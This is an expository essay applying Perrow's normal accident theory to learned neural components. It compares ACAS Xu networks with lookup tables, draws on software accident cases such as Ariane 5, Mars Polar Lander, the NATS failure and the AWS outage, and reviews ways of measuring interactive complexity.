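# Do learned neural components make systems more interactively complex than conventional software?

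## What interactive complexity means and how a learned component differs from written code

Interactive complexity is the degree to which the parts of a system can affect one another in unplanned ways that are hard to see or understand at the time. The sociologist Charles Perrow set out the idea in *Normal Accidents* (1984), a book about nuclear plants, chemical works, ships, aircraft and other hazardous technologies. Engineers have since begun to use neural networks, which learn their behaviour from examples, where programmers would once have written rules. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, argue that AI components make a system harder to understand and so more prone to the accidents Perrow described. By contrast, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, argue that AI systems are less novel than many people suppose, and that the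 older lessons of safety engineering cover them.

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, takes in the distance, direction and speed of an approaching aircraft, along with a few other quantities, and issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The advice originally came from a lookup table that covered 120 million situations and took up more than 2 gigabytes, too much for certified aircraft computers. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) trained neural networks to reproduce the table in 2.4 megabytes. Since the networks do the same job in the same aircraft, we can ask whether replacing the table with them makes unexpected interactions more likely.

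### Three Mile Island and Perrow's definition

Perrow's theory grew out of the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on March 28, 1979. The accident began when pumps stopped in the secondary cooling circuit, which carries heat away from the reactor's own water. According to *Book Review*, an Ohio University course's account of Perrow's book, they probably stopped because about a cup of water had leaked from a seal and caused a false control signal. Emergency pumps started, but valves that maintenance workers had closed two days earlier blocked the flow. A repair tag hid one of the two lights that might have alerted the operators. Pressure in the reactor rose, and a relief valve opened as it should have but then stuck open.

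The fourth failure was in the control room, where a panel light led the operators to believe that the relief valve had shut. The light showed only that the electric power holding the valve open had gone off, as TMIA's *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island* explains. The valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes, and over a third of the reactor's coolant escaped in the first 100 minutes. The plant also had no gauge for the water covering the core, so staff relied on the level in a connected tank, the pressurizer, according to the *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* by the NRC, the US nuclear regulator. Because that level was high, they cut back the emergency cooling water, and the core overheated. More than half of the core melted, although the NRC reports no detectable health effects from the small release of radioactivity.

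In an encyclopedia entry on the theory, *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow points out that three of the four failures had happened before, and that the staff could easily have handled any one of them alone, but the combination defeated them. He separates two kinds of accident. In a component failure accident, one or more parts fail, with consequences that follow a sequence the designers anticipated. In a system accident, or interaction accident, several failures combine in a way that neither the designers nor properly trained operators foresaw. (Later writers add accidents in which no part fails.) A complex plant can have either kind. In 1966, a loose piece of zirconium blocked the coolant at the Fermi reactor in Michigan, and part of the core melted. Perrow classed this as a component failure accident.

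Interaction accidents, which Perrow calls system accidents, are a small minority. US nuclear plants filed roughly 3,000 event reports a year. The *Book Review* relays Perrow's estimates that about a tenth of these reports described accidents and that perhaps 5 to 10 percent of those were system accidents. That comes to 15 to 30 a year, so a raw count of failures is a poor measure of interactive complexity.

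Extracts from the book's 1999 edition on a reader's blog, *normal accidents, Charles Perrow, 1999* (2022), add detail to the definition. Perrow treats interactive complexity as a property of a system, not of a single part or operator. A complex interaction can be unintended, or intended but so rare that people have forgotten it. An unplanned interaction does not count as complex if it is obvious, as when a crane operator sees the hoist fail above a boiler and knows what is about to happen. Perrow calls planned or visible interactions "linear" and thinks they predominate in all systems, even nuclear plants. Systems differ in degree. In the *Book Review*'s illustration, perhaps 90 percent of interactions are linear in the systems most exposed to interaction accidents, compared with 99 percent in others.

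Perrow lists eight marks of a complex system and pairs each with its opposite in a linear system. Critics object that nobody can measure them precisely, but they are still useful as a checklist.

| Mark of a complex system | Linear opposite | What the mark means |
|---|---|---|
| Proximity | Spatial segregation | Parts with unrelated jobs sit close enough to damage one another |
| Common-mode connections | Dedicated connections | One part serves several others, so its failure reaches all of them |
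| Interconnected subsystems | Segregated subsystems | Trouble in one subsystem can enter another |
| Limited substitutions | Easy substitutions | Few other parts, materials or people can fill a gap |
| Feedback loops | Few feedback loops | The effects of a part's output return to it as input |
| Multiple and interacting controls | Single-purpose, segregated controls | Adjusting one control changes what another one does |
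| Indirect information | Direct information | Operators have to infer the state of the system from signs |
| Limited understanding | Extensive understanding | Nobody fully knows how some of the processes work |

The panel light at Three Mile Island is a case of indirect information. Perrow's example of proximity is the tanker *Dauntless Colocotronis*, which scraped a sunken wreck in the Mississippi. The gash happened to be where an oil tank adjoined the pump room. Oil seeped through the pump room into the hot engine room, where it evaporated and exploded, an interaction between tank and engine that no designer had intended.

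### Four properties that people confuse with it

Tight coupling is the concept closest to interactive complexity. It means there is little slack between parts, so a disturbance spreads before anyone can step in. A dam is tightly coupled, but its failures are easy to understand. A university is interactively complex but loosely coupled, because people and decisions affect one another in unplanned ways, but there is usually time to find another teacher or withdraw a bad decision. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) says that tightly coupled design leads to interactive complexity. That may often be true in practice, but Perrow's dam shows that a system can be tightly coupled without being interactively complex, so a test of learned components has to hold coupling constant.

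Unreliability is also different from interactive complexity. A box of damp matches is extremely unreliable, but a match that fails to light has no effect on the next one, and the cause is easy to understand. Conversely, a system of very reliable parts can still have interaction accidents. Kroll and colleagues make this point about AI, arguing that benchmark scores are properties of the model, which is only one component, and that good scores do not establish that the system around it is safe.

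A system can be large and still have mostly linear interactions. A national postal service has an enormous number of parts, yet Perrow placed the post office near the linear, loosely coupled corner of his chart. The number of possible interaction patterns does grow very fast with size. *Agentic Software* (2026) gives it as 2 to the power *n*(*n* − 1)/2 for *n* components, because each pair either interacts or does not. Ten components make 45 pairs and about 35 trillion patterns. But this is an upper bound, and as the paper notes, real systems do not realize all of these patterns. For example, a production line of ten stations, each passing work to the next, uses nine of the 45 pairs.

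A part is opaque when people cannot tell how it works inside. People who call neural networks complex most often mean that they are opaque. Opacity can make an interaction harder to diagnose once it has started, but it does not by itself connect the part to any other. For example, few people who own a pocket calculator could explain its chip, yet the calculator is reliable, and it has little to interact with because it is connected only to its own keys and display.

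The drone system shows that these properties can change independently. Replacing the table with networks cut storage by a factor of about 1,000 and made the contents much harder to read, but it need not have changed the coupling to the rest of the aircraft. These facts don't establish whether the system became more interactively complex.

### How a network gets its behaviour

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers in it. Each unit in the network takes several inputs, multiplies each by a number called a weight, adds up the results together with one more adjustable number (the bias), and passes the total on. In the ACAS Xu networks a unit computes

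max(0, *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*)

where the *x*'s are the inputs, the *w*'s are the weights and *b* is the bias. The rule is to pass on a positive total and replace a negative one with zero. The units sit in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. The last layer produces a score for each of the five advisories.

At the start of training the weights are random and the advice is useless. The training program feeds in examples, in this case situations from the table, and compares the network's scores with the right ones. A formula called a loss function turns the differences into a single number for the error, *L*. The program then works out how *L* would change if each weight were slightly larger, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error:

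*w* ← *w* − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here *η* is the size of the step. The program repeats this step many times. The published ACAS Xu system has 45 such networks, each with six hidden layers of 50 units and about 13,300 adjustable numbers. Together they have about 600,000 adjustable numbers, which take up the 2.4 megabytes at four bytes each.

People still make important choices, but they shape the behaviour indirectly, by picking the examples, the arrangement of the layers and the loss function. Julian and colleagues found that a network trained with an ordinary squared-error loss kept the table's turning advisories only 72 to 74 percent of the time. They then changed the loss function to penalize more heavily the errors likely to alter which advisory ranked highest, and agreement rose to between 90 and 94 percent without anyone writing or editing a rule about when to turn.

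In conventional software, a programmer writes that rule. It might say that if another aircraft is within a certain distance on the left, the drone should turn right. A colleague can find the line containing the rule and read, question or change it. The network has no such line. Its advice in any one situation comes from thousands of weights that also produce its advice in the other situations it handles.

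Language models are much larger networks that work on text. Developers first train them to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents, then train them further to follow instructions and carry out tasks. A user or another program gives the model input text, called a prompt. A team that builds on a language model may never train anything itself. It might once have written a program to sort customers' complaints by urgency, but now it can write a prompt in ordinary English asking the model to sort them. These instructions are explicit, as they are in written code, but how the model responds to them still depends on its training.

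### What counts as a fair comparison

Learned components often do jobs for which nobody could write adequate rules, such as recognizing pedestrians in a camera image. If those systems have more accidents than a payroll program, the difficulty of the job may be the whole explanation. A team that installs a fast model may also remove the clerk who checked each decision, and the tighter coupling would then contribute a good deal to the accidents that follow. A fair comparison therefore keeps the task, the coupling and the surrounding system the same and changes only the component. It also counts interaction accidents in the conventional version, since conventional software has had many of them.

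ACAS Xu comes fairly close to this standard, though an optimization program, not a programmer, produced the original table. The table is still explicit, and an engineer can look up any entry. In simulations of millions of encounters, Julian and colleagues found that the networks did better than the table on most measures of safety and efficiency and slightly worse on one. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) later compared five of the 45 networks with the tables, state by state, in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*. The networks agreed with the tables 92 to 99 percent of the time when the tables advised no action, but 57 to 70 percent of the time when the tables called for a turn.

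These figures are hard to reconcile with the earlier 90 to 94 percent. The two teams may have used different versions of the table, since Boniol and colleagues describe five tables of nearly 90 million states each, several times the size of the 2018 grid. They were also presenting a rival method of compression. Disagreement with the table is not always dangerous, since the networks outperformed it in simulation. Still, a network could plausibly match the table across the large, uneventful regions and differ from it in the narrow ones where the advice matters most, and an average over all states would not show this.

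Both the table and network versions of ACAS Xu contain a feedback loop, because each advisory becomes an input to the next decision. In the table version, the previous advisory determines which of five tables the system consults. In the network version, it helps determine which of the 45 networks the system uses, so a wrong advisory can change which network handles the next decision. Different errors can therefore pass through the loop than before. Some engineers propose keeping parts of the original table as a "safety net" for regions where a network is unreliable, which adds another component and a rule for switching between the two. Boniol and colleagues observe that this makes the overall architecture more complex.

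The original question therefore has two parts. The first is whether a learned component creates more unplanned pathways through which parts can affect one another. The second is whether it makes effects that travel along such pathways harder for people to see and understand in time. Perrow's marks divide in roughly the same way. Proximity, common-mode connections, interconnected subsystems, feedback loops and interacting controls concern pathways, while indirect information and limited understanding concern what people can know. The two answers could easily differ, since a network might leave the connections unchanged and only make trouble harder to trace, or it might open new pathways whose effects are easy to see.

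An older episode in control engineering suggests that a system can become both harder to predict and harder to understand. Williams and Yampolskiy recount how engineers in the 1970s and 1980s began to replace fixed controllers with adaptive ones, which adjust their own coefficients while they run. Some of these worked properly for a long time, suddenly broke into oscillation, and then settled down again. This happened because the signals from a steady plant carried too little information to keep the coefficients accurate, so the coefficients drifted. Designers could not predict this "bursting" because it appeared only when a controller was running a real plant, and operators who had never seen it could not make sense of it. The parallel with neural networks is only partial, because an adaptive controller changes while it is in use, whereas the weights of the ACAS Xu networks stay fixed after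 training.

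## Interaction accidents in conventional software

Conventional software already has interaction accidents, so the question is whether learned components add to them. In four such accidents from 1996 to 2025, the parts at fault ran on explicit rules. The official reports are detailed enough to show which parts worked as designed, what the designers had overlooked, and how much the people in charge could see.

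### Old rules in new conditions

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its launch sequence on June 4, 1996. It steered using two inertial reference units, which measure a rocket's orientation and movement. One unit was active and the other, with identical hardware and software, ran as a backup. The software came almost unchanged from the older Ariane 4. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to a routine that aligns the unit on the ground and serves no purpose after lift-off. On Ariane 4, the routine kept running for roughly the first 40 seconds of flight so that launch teams could quickly restart a countdown stopped in its final seconds, which they did once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different preparation sequence and did not need this feature, but the engineers kept it, presumably because they did not want to alter software that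 worked.

The routine calculated a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed, then converted it from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit one whose maximum value is 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4, and the number exceeded that limit. Engineers had identified seven variables that might cause this kind of error, but protected only four to limit the computer's workload. They reasoned that the other three were physically limited or had a large margin of safety, but they were wrong about this one. The backup unit hit the error first and shut down, and the active unit did the same about 0.05 seconds later. The active unit also sent a diagnostic pattern, which the main computer processed as flight data. The main computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened, and the rocket turned so sharply that the air tore it apart.

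Much of this followed the specification, which required a unit to shut down after any such error. The designers had in mind random hardware faults, which a backup can cover. But the backup shared the design error, so the shutdown rule disabled what the board called "two still healthy critical units of equipment." This was a common-mode failure, in which several parts fail from a shared cause. The project's partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, and nobody tested the unit against it. The board found that a ground test with simulated flight signals would have exposed the problem. Nobody could have intervened during the flight, because the two units shut down within a tenth of a second of each other.

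NASA probably lost its Mars Polar Lander on December 3, 1999, to a similar mismatch between a program and its surroundings. A Special Review Board at JPL, the NASA laboratory that managed the mission, investigated the loss. *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) expresses little doubt that the descent engines shut down too early, though other causes remain possible because the lander sent no data during its descent. Each of the three landing legs had a sensor to detect touchdown. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or the lander might tip over. But when the legs sprang open about 1,500 meters up, the jolt could set off the sensors, typically for 5 to 33 milliseconds.

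The flight program read each sensor every 10 milliseconds and recorded a touchdown if two readings in a row were positive. A false signal of 20 milliseconds or more would always produce two such readings, and the program never cleared the record. At 40 meters, it looked for faulty sensors by checking whether any was already signalling contact. By then the false signal had passed and the sensor seemed healthy, but the recorded touchdown remained in memory. The program cut the engines, and the lander fell the rest of the way, hitting the ground at about 22 meters per second. Engineers later opened the legs of a sister lander twice at Mars-like temperatures, and the JPL Special Review Board reports that the resulting signals would have shut down the engines both times.

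The sensors behaved as such sensors usually do, and the code largely matched the requirements the programmers received. The programmers had the software start reading the sensors early to keep the processor's load steady, because sudden changes in load had caused trouble on other missions. A higher-level requirement prohibited using the readings until the lander was close to the ground, but nobody copied it into the software requirements. A test of the legs revealed the false signal in June 1997, but the team did not consider it when reviewing the code two weeks later, and the engineer responsible for the sensors was absent from the review. A full test in 1998 might have caught the error, but a wiring mistake kept the sensors from registering anything, and the team did not repeat the test after correcting the wiring. Shortly before the landing, a JPL safety team listed a premature touchdown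 signal as a possible failure, but the contractor's description of the software reassured them.

### Failures that spread through backups and repairs

On August 28, 2023, a public holiday, the UK's air traffic control company, NATS, lost the ability to process flight plans automatically. NATS (2023) wrote in its preliminary report that probably more than 1,500 flights were cancelled that day. The CAA's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), which a panel wrote for the UK aviation regulator, estimates that the failure affected over 700,000 people and cost £75 million to £100 million.

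The incident began with a valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic across Europe, had added extra waypoints (named positions along the route) in the usual way. NATS's software had to work out where the aircraft would enter and leave UK airspace. It found the entry point, then searched the airline's original plan for the exit point and, failing that, the next waypoint on the route, but neither was there. The waypoint after that was Deauville in France, which has the code DVL. The original plan did contain DVL, but as the code for Devil's Lake in North Dakota, about 4,000 nautical miles from Deauville.

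The resulting route had the flight leaving UK airspace before entering it. The software stopped, as designed, to keep bad data from reaching controllers. The backup took over, ran the same program on the same plan and also stopped, all in less than 20 seconds. The two machines had separate rooms, power supplies and data feeds, which protected them against a power cut but not an error in their shared software. Staff could enter only about 60 plans an hour by hand, compared with about 800 an hour for the automatic system at busy times.

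Restarting the software did not help, because the message system that delivered the plans removed a plan from its queue only after receiving an acknowledgement, and the software always stopped before it could send one. Each time the two reconnected, the message system delivered the same plan and the software stopped again. According to the CAA review, both systems were working as designed.

The engineers knew immediately that processing had stopped, but the basic log entry did not identify the flight plan responsible. They understood each system well but knew less about how the two worked together. NATS's final report records that they contacted the manufacturer at 12:39, just over four hours after the failure. By 12:58 the manufacturer had told them how to isolate the plan, although nobody yet knew why it had caused the failure.

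This case is hard to classify because it was partly a component failure. NATS's design document covered duplicate waypoint names, but the manufacturer accidentally left that logic out of the code. Still, the omission had not shut down both machines in more than 15 million flight plans, because it mattered only when a plan combined six particular attributes. The identical backup and the message queue then turned one unprocessable plan into a national disruption.

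Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power over the internet, had a failure on October 19 and 20, 2025, that spread further. It started in DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services rely on. Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, the internet's directory, which converts a service's name into numerical addresses. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) explains that one program, the Planner, draws up lists of addresses called plans. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, independently put the plans into effect, so that the work can continue if one copy fails. The failure took four steps:

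1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in force, then ran into unusually long delays.
2. A second Enactor put a much newer plan into effect and started deleting old ones.
3. The first Enactor, relying on a check that was now out of date, replaced the newer plan with its own old one.
4. The second Enactor deleted that plan because of its age, and all the addresses for DynamoDB's regional service disappeared.

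Applying plans and deleting old ones were both normal operations. The design depended on an unstated assumption that an Enactor would finish before its initial check went out of date. The deletion also left the records in a state that no Enactor could repair, so engineers had to fix them by hand. They identified the DNS records as the source within 50 minutes and restored them in a little over two and a half hours.

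The outage continued for almost another 12 hours because the recovery caused new problems. EC2, the AWS service that supplies virtual computers, tracks its physical servers with temporary records called leases, many of which had expired. When DynamoDB came back, EC2's management system had so many leases to renew that they timed out before it could finish, and the retries added to the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this, and its engineers tried several remedies before they limited incoming work and restarted some of the machines. Later, automatic health checks began testing new servers before their network settings had arrived, and removed healthy equipment from service. The changing results put more load on the health-check system and delayed it further, a feedback loop of the kind on Perrow's list. The staff found the original fault fairly quickly but had much less warning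 of what the repair would do.

### Features that are correct but conflict

A programming error contributed to both the British and AWS failures, but two pieces of software can conflict even if neither contains an error. Telephone engineers studied this closely in the 1990s, when companies were adding many new services to their networks, and called it the feature interaction problem. The standard example is call waiting and call forwarding. With call waiting, if a customer is on the phone and someone else rings, the network plays a tone so that the customer can switch calls. With call forwarding on busy, the network responds to the same event by sending the second caller to another number. If a customer has both features, the network cannot meet both specifications, because it cannot hold the second call on the line and also send it elsewhere.

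Features can also conflict without responding to the same event. Suppose Ann blocks all calls from her phone to Carl, then rings Bob, who forwards his calls to Carl. The network checks Bob's number against her blocked list, finds no match, and connects her to Carl. Blocking works only if the number a person dials determines who answers. Adding forwarding made that condition false without any change to the blocking feature.

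Engineers can settle the first conflict by giving one feature priority. For example, the network might play the call-waiting tone first and forward the call only if the customer ignores it. But this rule appears in neither specification, and somebody has to notice that it is needed. Testing each feature separately will not reveal the conflict. A network with 20 features has 190 pairs to check, and a twenty-first feature adds another 20.

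The AWS failure has the same structure. An Enactor should apply the plan it holds, and deleting very old plans is also sensible, but the deletion is safe only if none of those plans is in use. Similarly, the alignment routine on Ariane 5 had worked for years on Ariane 4, and the new trajectory was right for the new rocket.

### Leveson's argument

In *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*, Nancy Leveson, an MIT professor of aeronautics, concludes from cases like these that software accidents usually come from the way components combine and from missing or mistaken requirements. Making each component more reliable, she argues, will not prevent them. She reasons that software, unlike a valve, cannot wear out or break at random, so every error in it is a design error. She adds, from accident reports, that in almost all the software-related accidents she knows of, the software kept running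 but did the wrong thing, and that in most of them the components met their specifications.

Engineers traditionally add backups to protect against random faults, but a second copy of a program contains the same design errors as the first, as Ariane 5 and the UK failure both showed. Leveson argues that redundancy can also cause accidents, because it adds complexity. AWS is an example, since the failure came from two Enactors interfering with each other. But accident reports leave out the occasions when a spare machine took over from a broken one, so we cannot use them to judge whether redundancy does more harm than good.

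Leveson examined five spacecraft losses, including Ariane 5 and Mars Polar Lander, and chose them because software was involved, so her sample can reveal a common pattern but not how often it occurs. Two of the five also involved plain mistakes inside one component. An engineer entered a wrong constant into the navigation software of a Titan rocket, which left a military satellite in a useless orbit. The Mars Climate Orbiter was lost after programmers used English units instead of metric ones in a ground software file. In both cases, other parts of the system then acted on the wrong numbers. Her evidence therefore supports her account of how software errors turn into accidents better than it supports the claim that the individual components were sound.

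She also considers fault-tree analysis poorly suited to design errors. In this method, engineers start from a possible accident and work backwards through everything that could cause it. The evidence from the Mars investigation is mixed. Fault-tree analysis flagged the early touchdown signal before landing, but the engineers dismissed the problem because they trusted a description of the code. After the loss, the method led the JPL Special Review Board to a separate design error that several code reviews had missed, in the logic that should have switched the lander to a backup radio receiver.

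### How common these failures are

*Fail through the Cracks* (Tang, Bhandari and colleagues, 2023) examined how often cloud systems fail through their interactions, which investigations of famous accidents cannot show. It attributed 11 of 55 publicly reported incidents at major cloud providers, or 20 percent, to interactions between separate systems. It also analysed 120 such failures among seven widely used open-source systems. About half arose in the exchange of data between systems, about a third in their configuration and monitoring, and the rest in how they coordinated their work.

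The 20 percent figure is higher than Perrow's estimate for nuclear plants, but the two are not directly comparable because Tang and colleagues counted any failure that came from a mismatch between systems, while Perrow counted only unforeseen combinations. Companies also tend to publish detailed reports only on their more serious outages. The 120 open-source cases show what kinds of interaction failure occur, but not how common they are, because the researchers selected only interaction failures. Still, even as a rough figure, one in five is a high baseline for conventional software.

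### Finding and fixing the cause

In conventional software's favour, investigators traced each of the four failures to something specific that an engineer could change. The Ariane board recovered both inertial units from the wreckage, read their memories, found the unprotected conversion in the code and reproduced the failure in simulation. It reported about five weeks after starting work and recommended switching off the alignment routine immediately after lift-off.

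An engineer testing the 2001 lander discovered the Mars Polar Lander error by accident. The engineer pressed a touchdown button too early and released it, and the engines later shut down ahead of time. The 2001 project fixed the error by adding a single line of code that reset the stored touchdown signal. NATS installed its software fix within 21 days. AWS turned off the DNS automation worldwide and said it would fix the timing error before turning the automation back on.

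These repairs were narrow. Correcting one rule about waypoint names would not change how NATS checked new software or where it relied on identical programs in its backups, so the panel that reviewed the UK failure also asked NATS to reconsider both. Investigators also do not always find a cause. Two small probes that travelled to Mars with the Polar Lander fell silent too, and the same board could not find a probable cause for their loss. But once investigators had identified the line missing from the lander's program, they could explain exactly what it should do and why its absence mattered, whereas the ACAS Xu networks have no such line to correct.

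## Counting components and the interactions among them

Several writers argue that neural networks are interactively complex because they have so many parts. Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, add AI to Perrow's chart of technologies and conclude that it fits his description of a complex system. They point out that nobody can tell from a deep network how it will respond to a new input. They also cite the size of GPT-3, a language model from 2020 with 175 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). Finally, a single network now often replaces a chain of separate steps, which removes the checks between them. Early translation software, for example, labelled the parts of speech, replaced the words and then worked out the word endings, and checks between these steps could stop an error from spreading.

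Bianchi and colleagues build on earlier work that applied Perrow's theory to AI, including a 2018 paper by Matthijs Maas on regulating "normal AI accidents." Williams and Yampolskiy argue similarly and add that the danger grows as AI components take over more of a system's work.

When we can't interpret a network, its opacity can hide an interaction without creating one. Claims about the parameter count and the lost checks describe what a system contains, so they depend on what we decide to count.

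### Parameters and parts

The argument from parameters assumes that a parameter is a part in Perrow's sense, and that more parts bring more unplanned interactions. Perrow's post office is a counterexample to the second assumption, because it has a vast number of parts but mostly linear interactions. ACAS Xu is a problem for the first assumption. Its networks store about a thousandth as many numbers as the table they replaced, so if every stored number were a part, the networks would be far simpler than the table, which few people would accept.

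How the numbers combine matters more than how many there are. Suppose a lender scores applicants with the formula

score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

In a weighted sum, no input changes the effect of any other, even with a million inputs and a million weights. For example, an extra year in a job adds the same amount to an applicant's score whatever the applicant earns. A rule that lights a lamp whenever an odd number of 20 switches are up contains far more interaction, though it has no adjustable numbers. Flipping one switch always changes the lamp, but whether the lamp goes on or off depends on the other 19 switches.

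Parameters also differ from valves and pumps in how they fail. A valve can stick while the rest of the plant works normally, but a network's parameters are numbers in memory that keep their trained values unless the hardware is faulty.

*Perrow's `System Accidents'*, an essay that applies the theory to aviation, offers a more useful unit, the interface between parts. It uses "interactive complexity" to mean how complex these interfaces are, and adds that an interface can itself count as a part. Counting interfaces could reverse the conclusion, because a network that replaces a chain of steps also removes the connections between those steps.

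### One network in place of many modules

Driving software is a good test of this idea. The traditional design is modular: one part interprets the sensors, another predicts what other road users will do, another plans a path, and another controls the steering and brakes. Apollo, a driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, has this design. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *A First Look at the Integration of Machine Learning Models*, searched the 620,000 lines of code in version 5.0 and found 28 trained models. Kästner, Kang and Apel (2021), in *Feature Interactions on Steroids*, cite the same study but give the number as 18, probably because they counted the models in its diagram, where variants can share a box. The 28 models also do not all run together. For instance, four detect obstacles by camera, and developers choose one in a settings file. Even the number of components therefore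 depends on whether we include variants and spares.

The models affect one another in several ways. The traffic-light detector passes the position of each light to another model, which recognizes its color. The lane detector helps calibrate the camera, and the software uses that calibration to adjust the estimated positions of obstacles. Another model predicts where a car will go by combining the car's past movements with the position of the lanes.

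Much of the code between the models corrects their output. It throws out impossible results, such as a traffic light with a negative area, and by default treats a light's color as unknown if no color scores above 0.5. When the detector briefly loses the color, the code can restore it from earlier images, using rules such as that a yellow light does not turn green next. Many of these parts share what Perrow calls a common-mode connection because they rely on the same detailed map, which Peng and colleagues call a possible single point of failure.

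Apollo is not unusual in this respect. Peldszus, Knopp and colleagues (2024) note in *Towards ML Integration* that perception software in robots and self-driving cars can easily contain more than 30 models.

End-to-end driving replaces the chain with one network that takes in sensor data and produces steering and speed commands. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) reports that Tesla did this in 2024 with version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software, replacing thousands of lines of hand-written rules with a single network. On a simple count, 28 models form 378 pairs that might interact, 18 form 153, and a single model forms none.

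*End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) describes problems with modular systems that merging the modules might relieve. If one module misreads a traffic light, the planner can choose a path that leads to a collision. Engineers find the connections between modules hard to maintain, because different driving situations call for different ones. Modules also discard information. An obstacle detector typically passes on only a box and a label, without the surrounding scene that might have helped the planner.

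Merging programs into a single network does remove some interactions. Separately written programs can use mismatched units, formats or timing, as they did in the Mars Climate Orbiter and AWS failures, and a single network has no internal boundaries where this can happen. This could matter a good deal, since about half of the 120 cloud failures in the last section arose when systems exchanged data. But the network still has to exchange data with the sensors, the brakes and, in many cars, a human supervisor.

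Other interactions come from the task itself. A car's response to a green light must depend on whether a pedestrian is still crossing, however the software is built. Apollo has a written rule about yellow lights, whereas an end-to-end network must learn something equivalent from examples. Nebot and Berrio Perez explain that training adjusts the whole network together, so its intermediate stages adapt to the final driving decision. This may well produce better driving, but it also makes the stages depend on one another in ways that no engineer wrote down.

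Many mergers are also incomplete. *Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* (2026) describes a redesign of UniAD, a driving network that still has separate modules for mapping, tracking and planning, although they are trained together. The redesign connects the mapping, tracking and occupancy modules directly to the planner, which had depended on information relayed through several stages. UniAD looks like one component with one set of outputs from outside, but it contains several components, and the redesign added connections among them.

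A merged network also has some of Perrow's other marks of interactive complexity. If the same network handles traffic lights, pedestrians and steering, a fault can affect all three jobs, which makes the network a common-mode connection. It also limits substitutions, because engineers can't replace the lane detector on its own. Kapse and Nebot and Berrio Perez all consider modular systems easier to debug. The lost checks therefore support Bianchi and colleagues' argument better than the 175 billion parameters do. But losing checks makes errors harder to catch, which is different from adding new pathways, and a merger can also remove pathways.

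### Attempts to measure complexity

These disagreements would be easier to settle with an agreed measure, but Perrow did not provide one. In *The limits of normal accident theory*, the sociologist Andrew Hopkins (1999) objects that Perrow's concepts are so poorly defined that it is unclear which accidents the theory covers, and that the theory gives no criteria for measuring complexity or coupling.

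Frederick Wolf made an early attempt in a 2000 dissertation on oil refineries. He built a complexity index from the number of process units in a refinery and the pipes and junctions connecting them. Refineries with high complexity and tight coupling had more accidental releases, fires and explosions. This finding supports Perrow's theory, but the index relies on knowledge of refining and doesn't transfer to software.

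Sammarco (2005), in *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems*, tried to measure interactive complexity in computer systems. His test case was a simulated office-lighting controller with motion sensors, daylight sensors and a manual override. He drew its requirements as a graph, with a point for each variable and an arrow for each dependency between variables. He calculated 15 measures of the graph, chosen to represent three of Perrow's marks: interconnection, common-mode connections and interacting controls.

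Thirty-two volunteers used a simpler and a more complex version of the controller and rated how predictable, observable and usable each was. Sammarco discarded the data from four people, who had given almost everything top marks although observers saw them struggle. In one scenario, the median predictability score was 4.38 out of 5 for the simpler version and 2.42 for the more complex one. Five of the 15 measures correlated negatively with the ratings, with correlations between −0.27 and −0.54.

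The measure with the highest correlation was a form of cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a graph:

*V* = arrows − points + 2

Four points in a single chain have three arrows, so *V* is 1. With seven arrows among the same four points, *V* is 5.

The study was careful but narrow. The volunteers, most of whom had technical jobs, used one system and reported their impressions of it, and no accidents occurred. Sammarco acknowledges that the measures cannot predict outcomes and may not work for other systems.

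They also have the same problem as the count of modules. Each ACAS Xu network has five inputs and five outputs. If we draw only those and connect every input to every output, there are 10 points and 25 arrows, and *V* is 17. The corresponding part of the lookup table also scores 17, because Sammarco's method is based on what a system must do, not how it does it. If we also draw every unit inside the network, there are 310 points and 13,000 arrows, and *V* is 12,692. Both values are valid, but his experiment gives no reason to think that the larger one would track what an operator experiences.

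### How many conditions a failure needs

Another approach is to count the conditions that had to be true at the same time to cause each failure. This number is the interaction order. If a microwave oven fails only when the power is on high and the timer is at 20 minutes, the order is two.

*Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) compared several collections of software failures. Of 109 medical-device recalls with enough detail, 97 percent involved flaws that testers could have found by trying every pair of settings, and the most complicated needed four conditions. In an early web browser and a web server, one or two conditions caused more than 70 percent of the documented failures, and none needed more than six. The paper found the same general pattern in 329 error reports from a large NASA data system. NIST, the US standards agency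 that employed Kuhn, calls this pattern the interaction rule. According to its *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, most failures involve one or two factors, progressively fewer involve three or more, and all or nearly all involve no more than six.

The interaction order measures what triggers a failure, which can be much simpler than how the failure spreads. Kuhn and colleagues assign the Ariane 5 failure an order of one because high horizontal speed was enough to trigger it. But the loss also required an obsolete routine, two identical units and a computer that processed diagnostic data as flight data. A low order therefore doesn't rule out an interaction accident, although it makes the trigger easier to find by testing. The British flight-plan failure, with its six attributes, would be at the top of the range.

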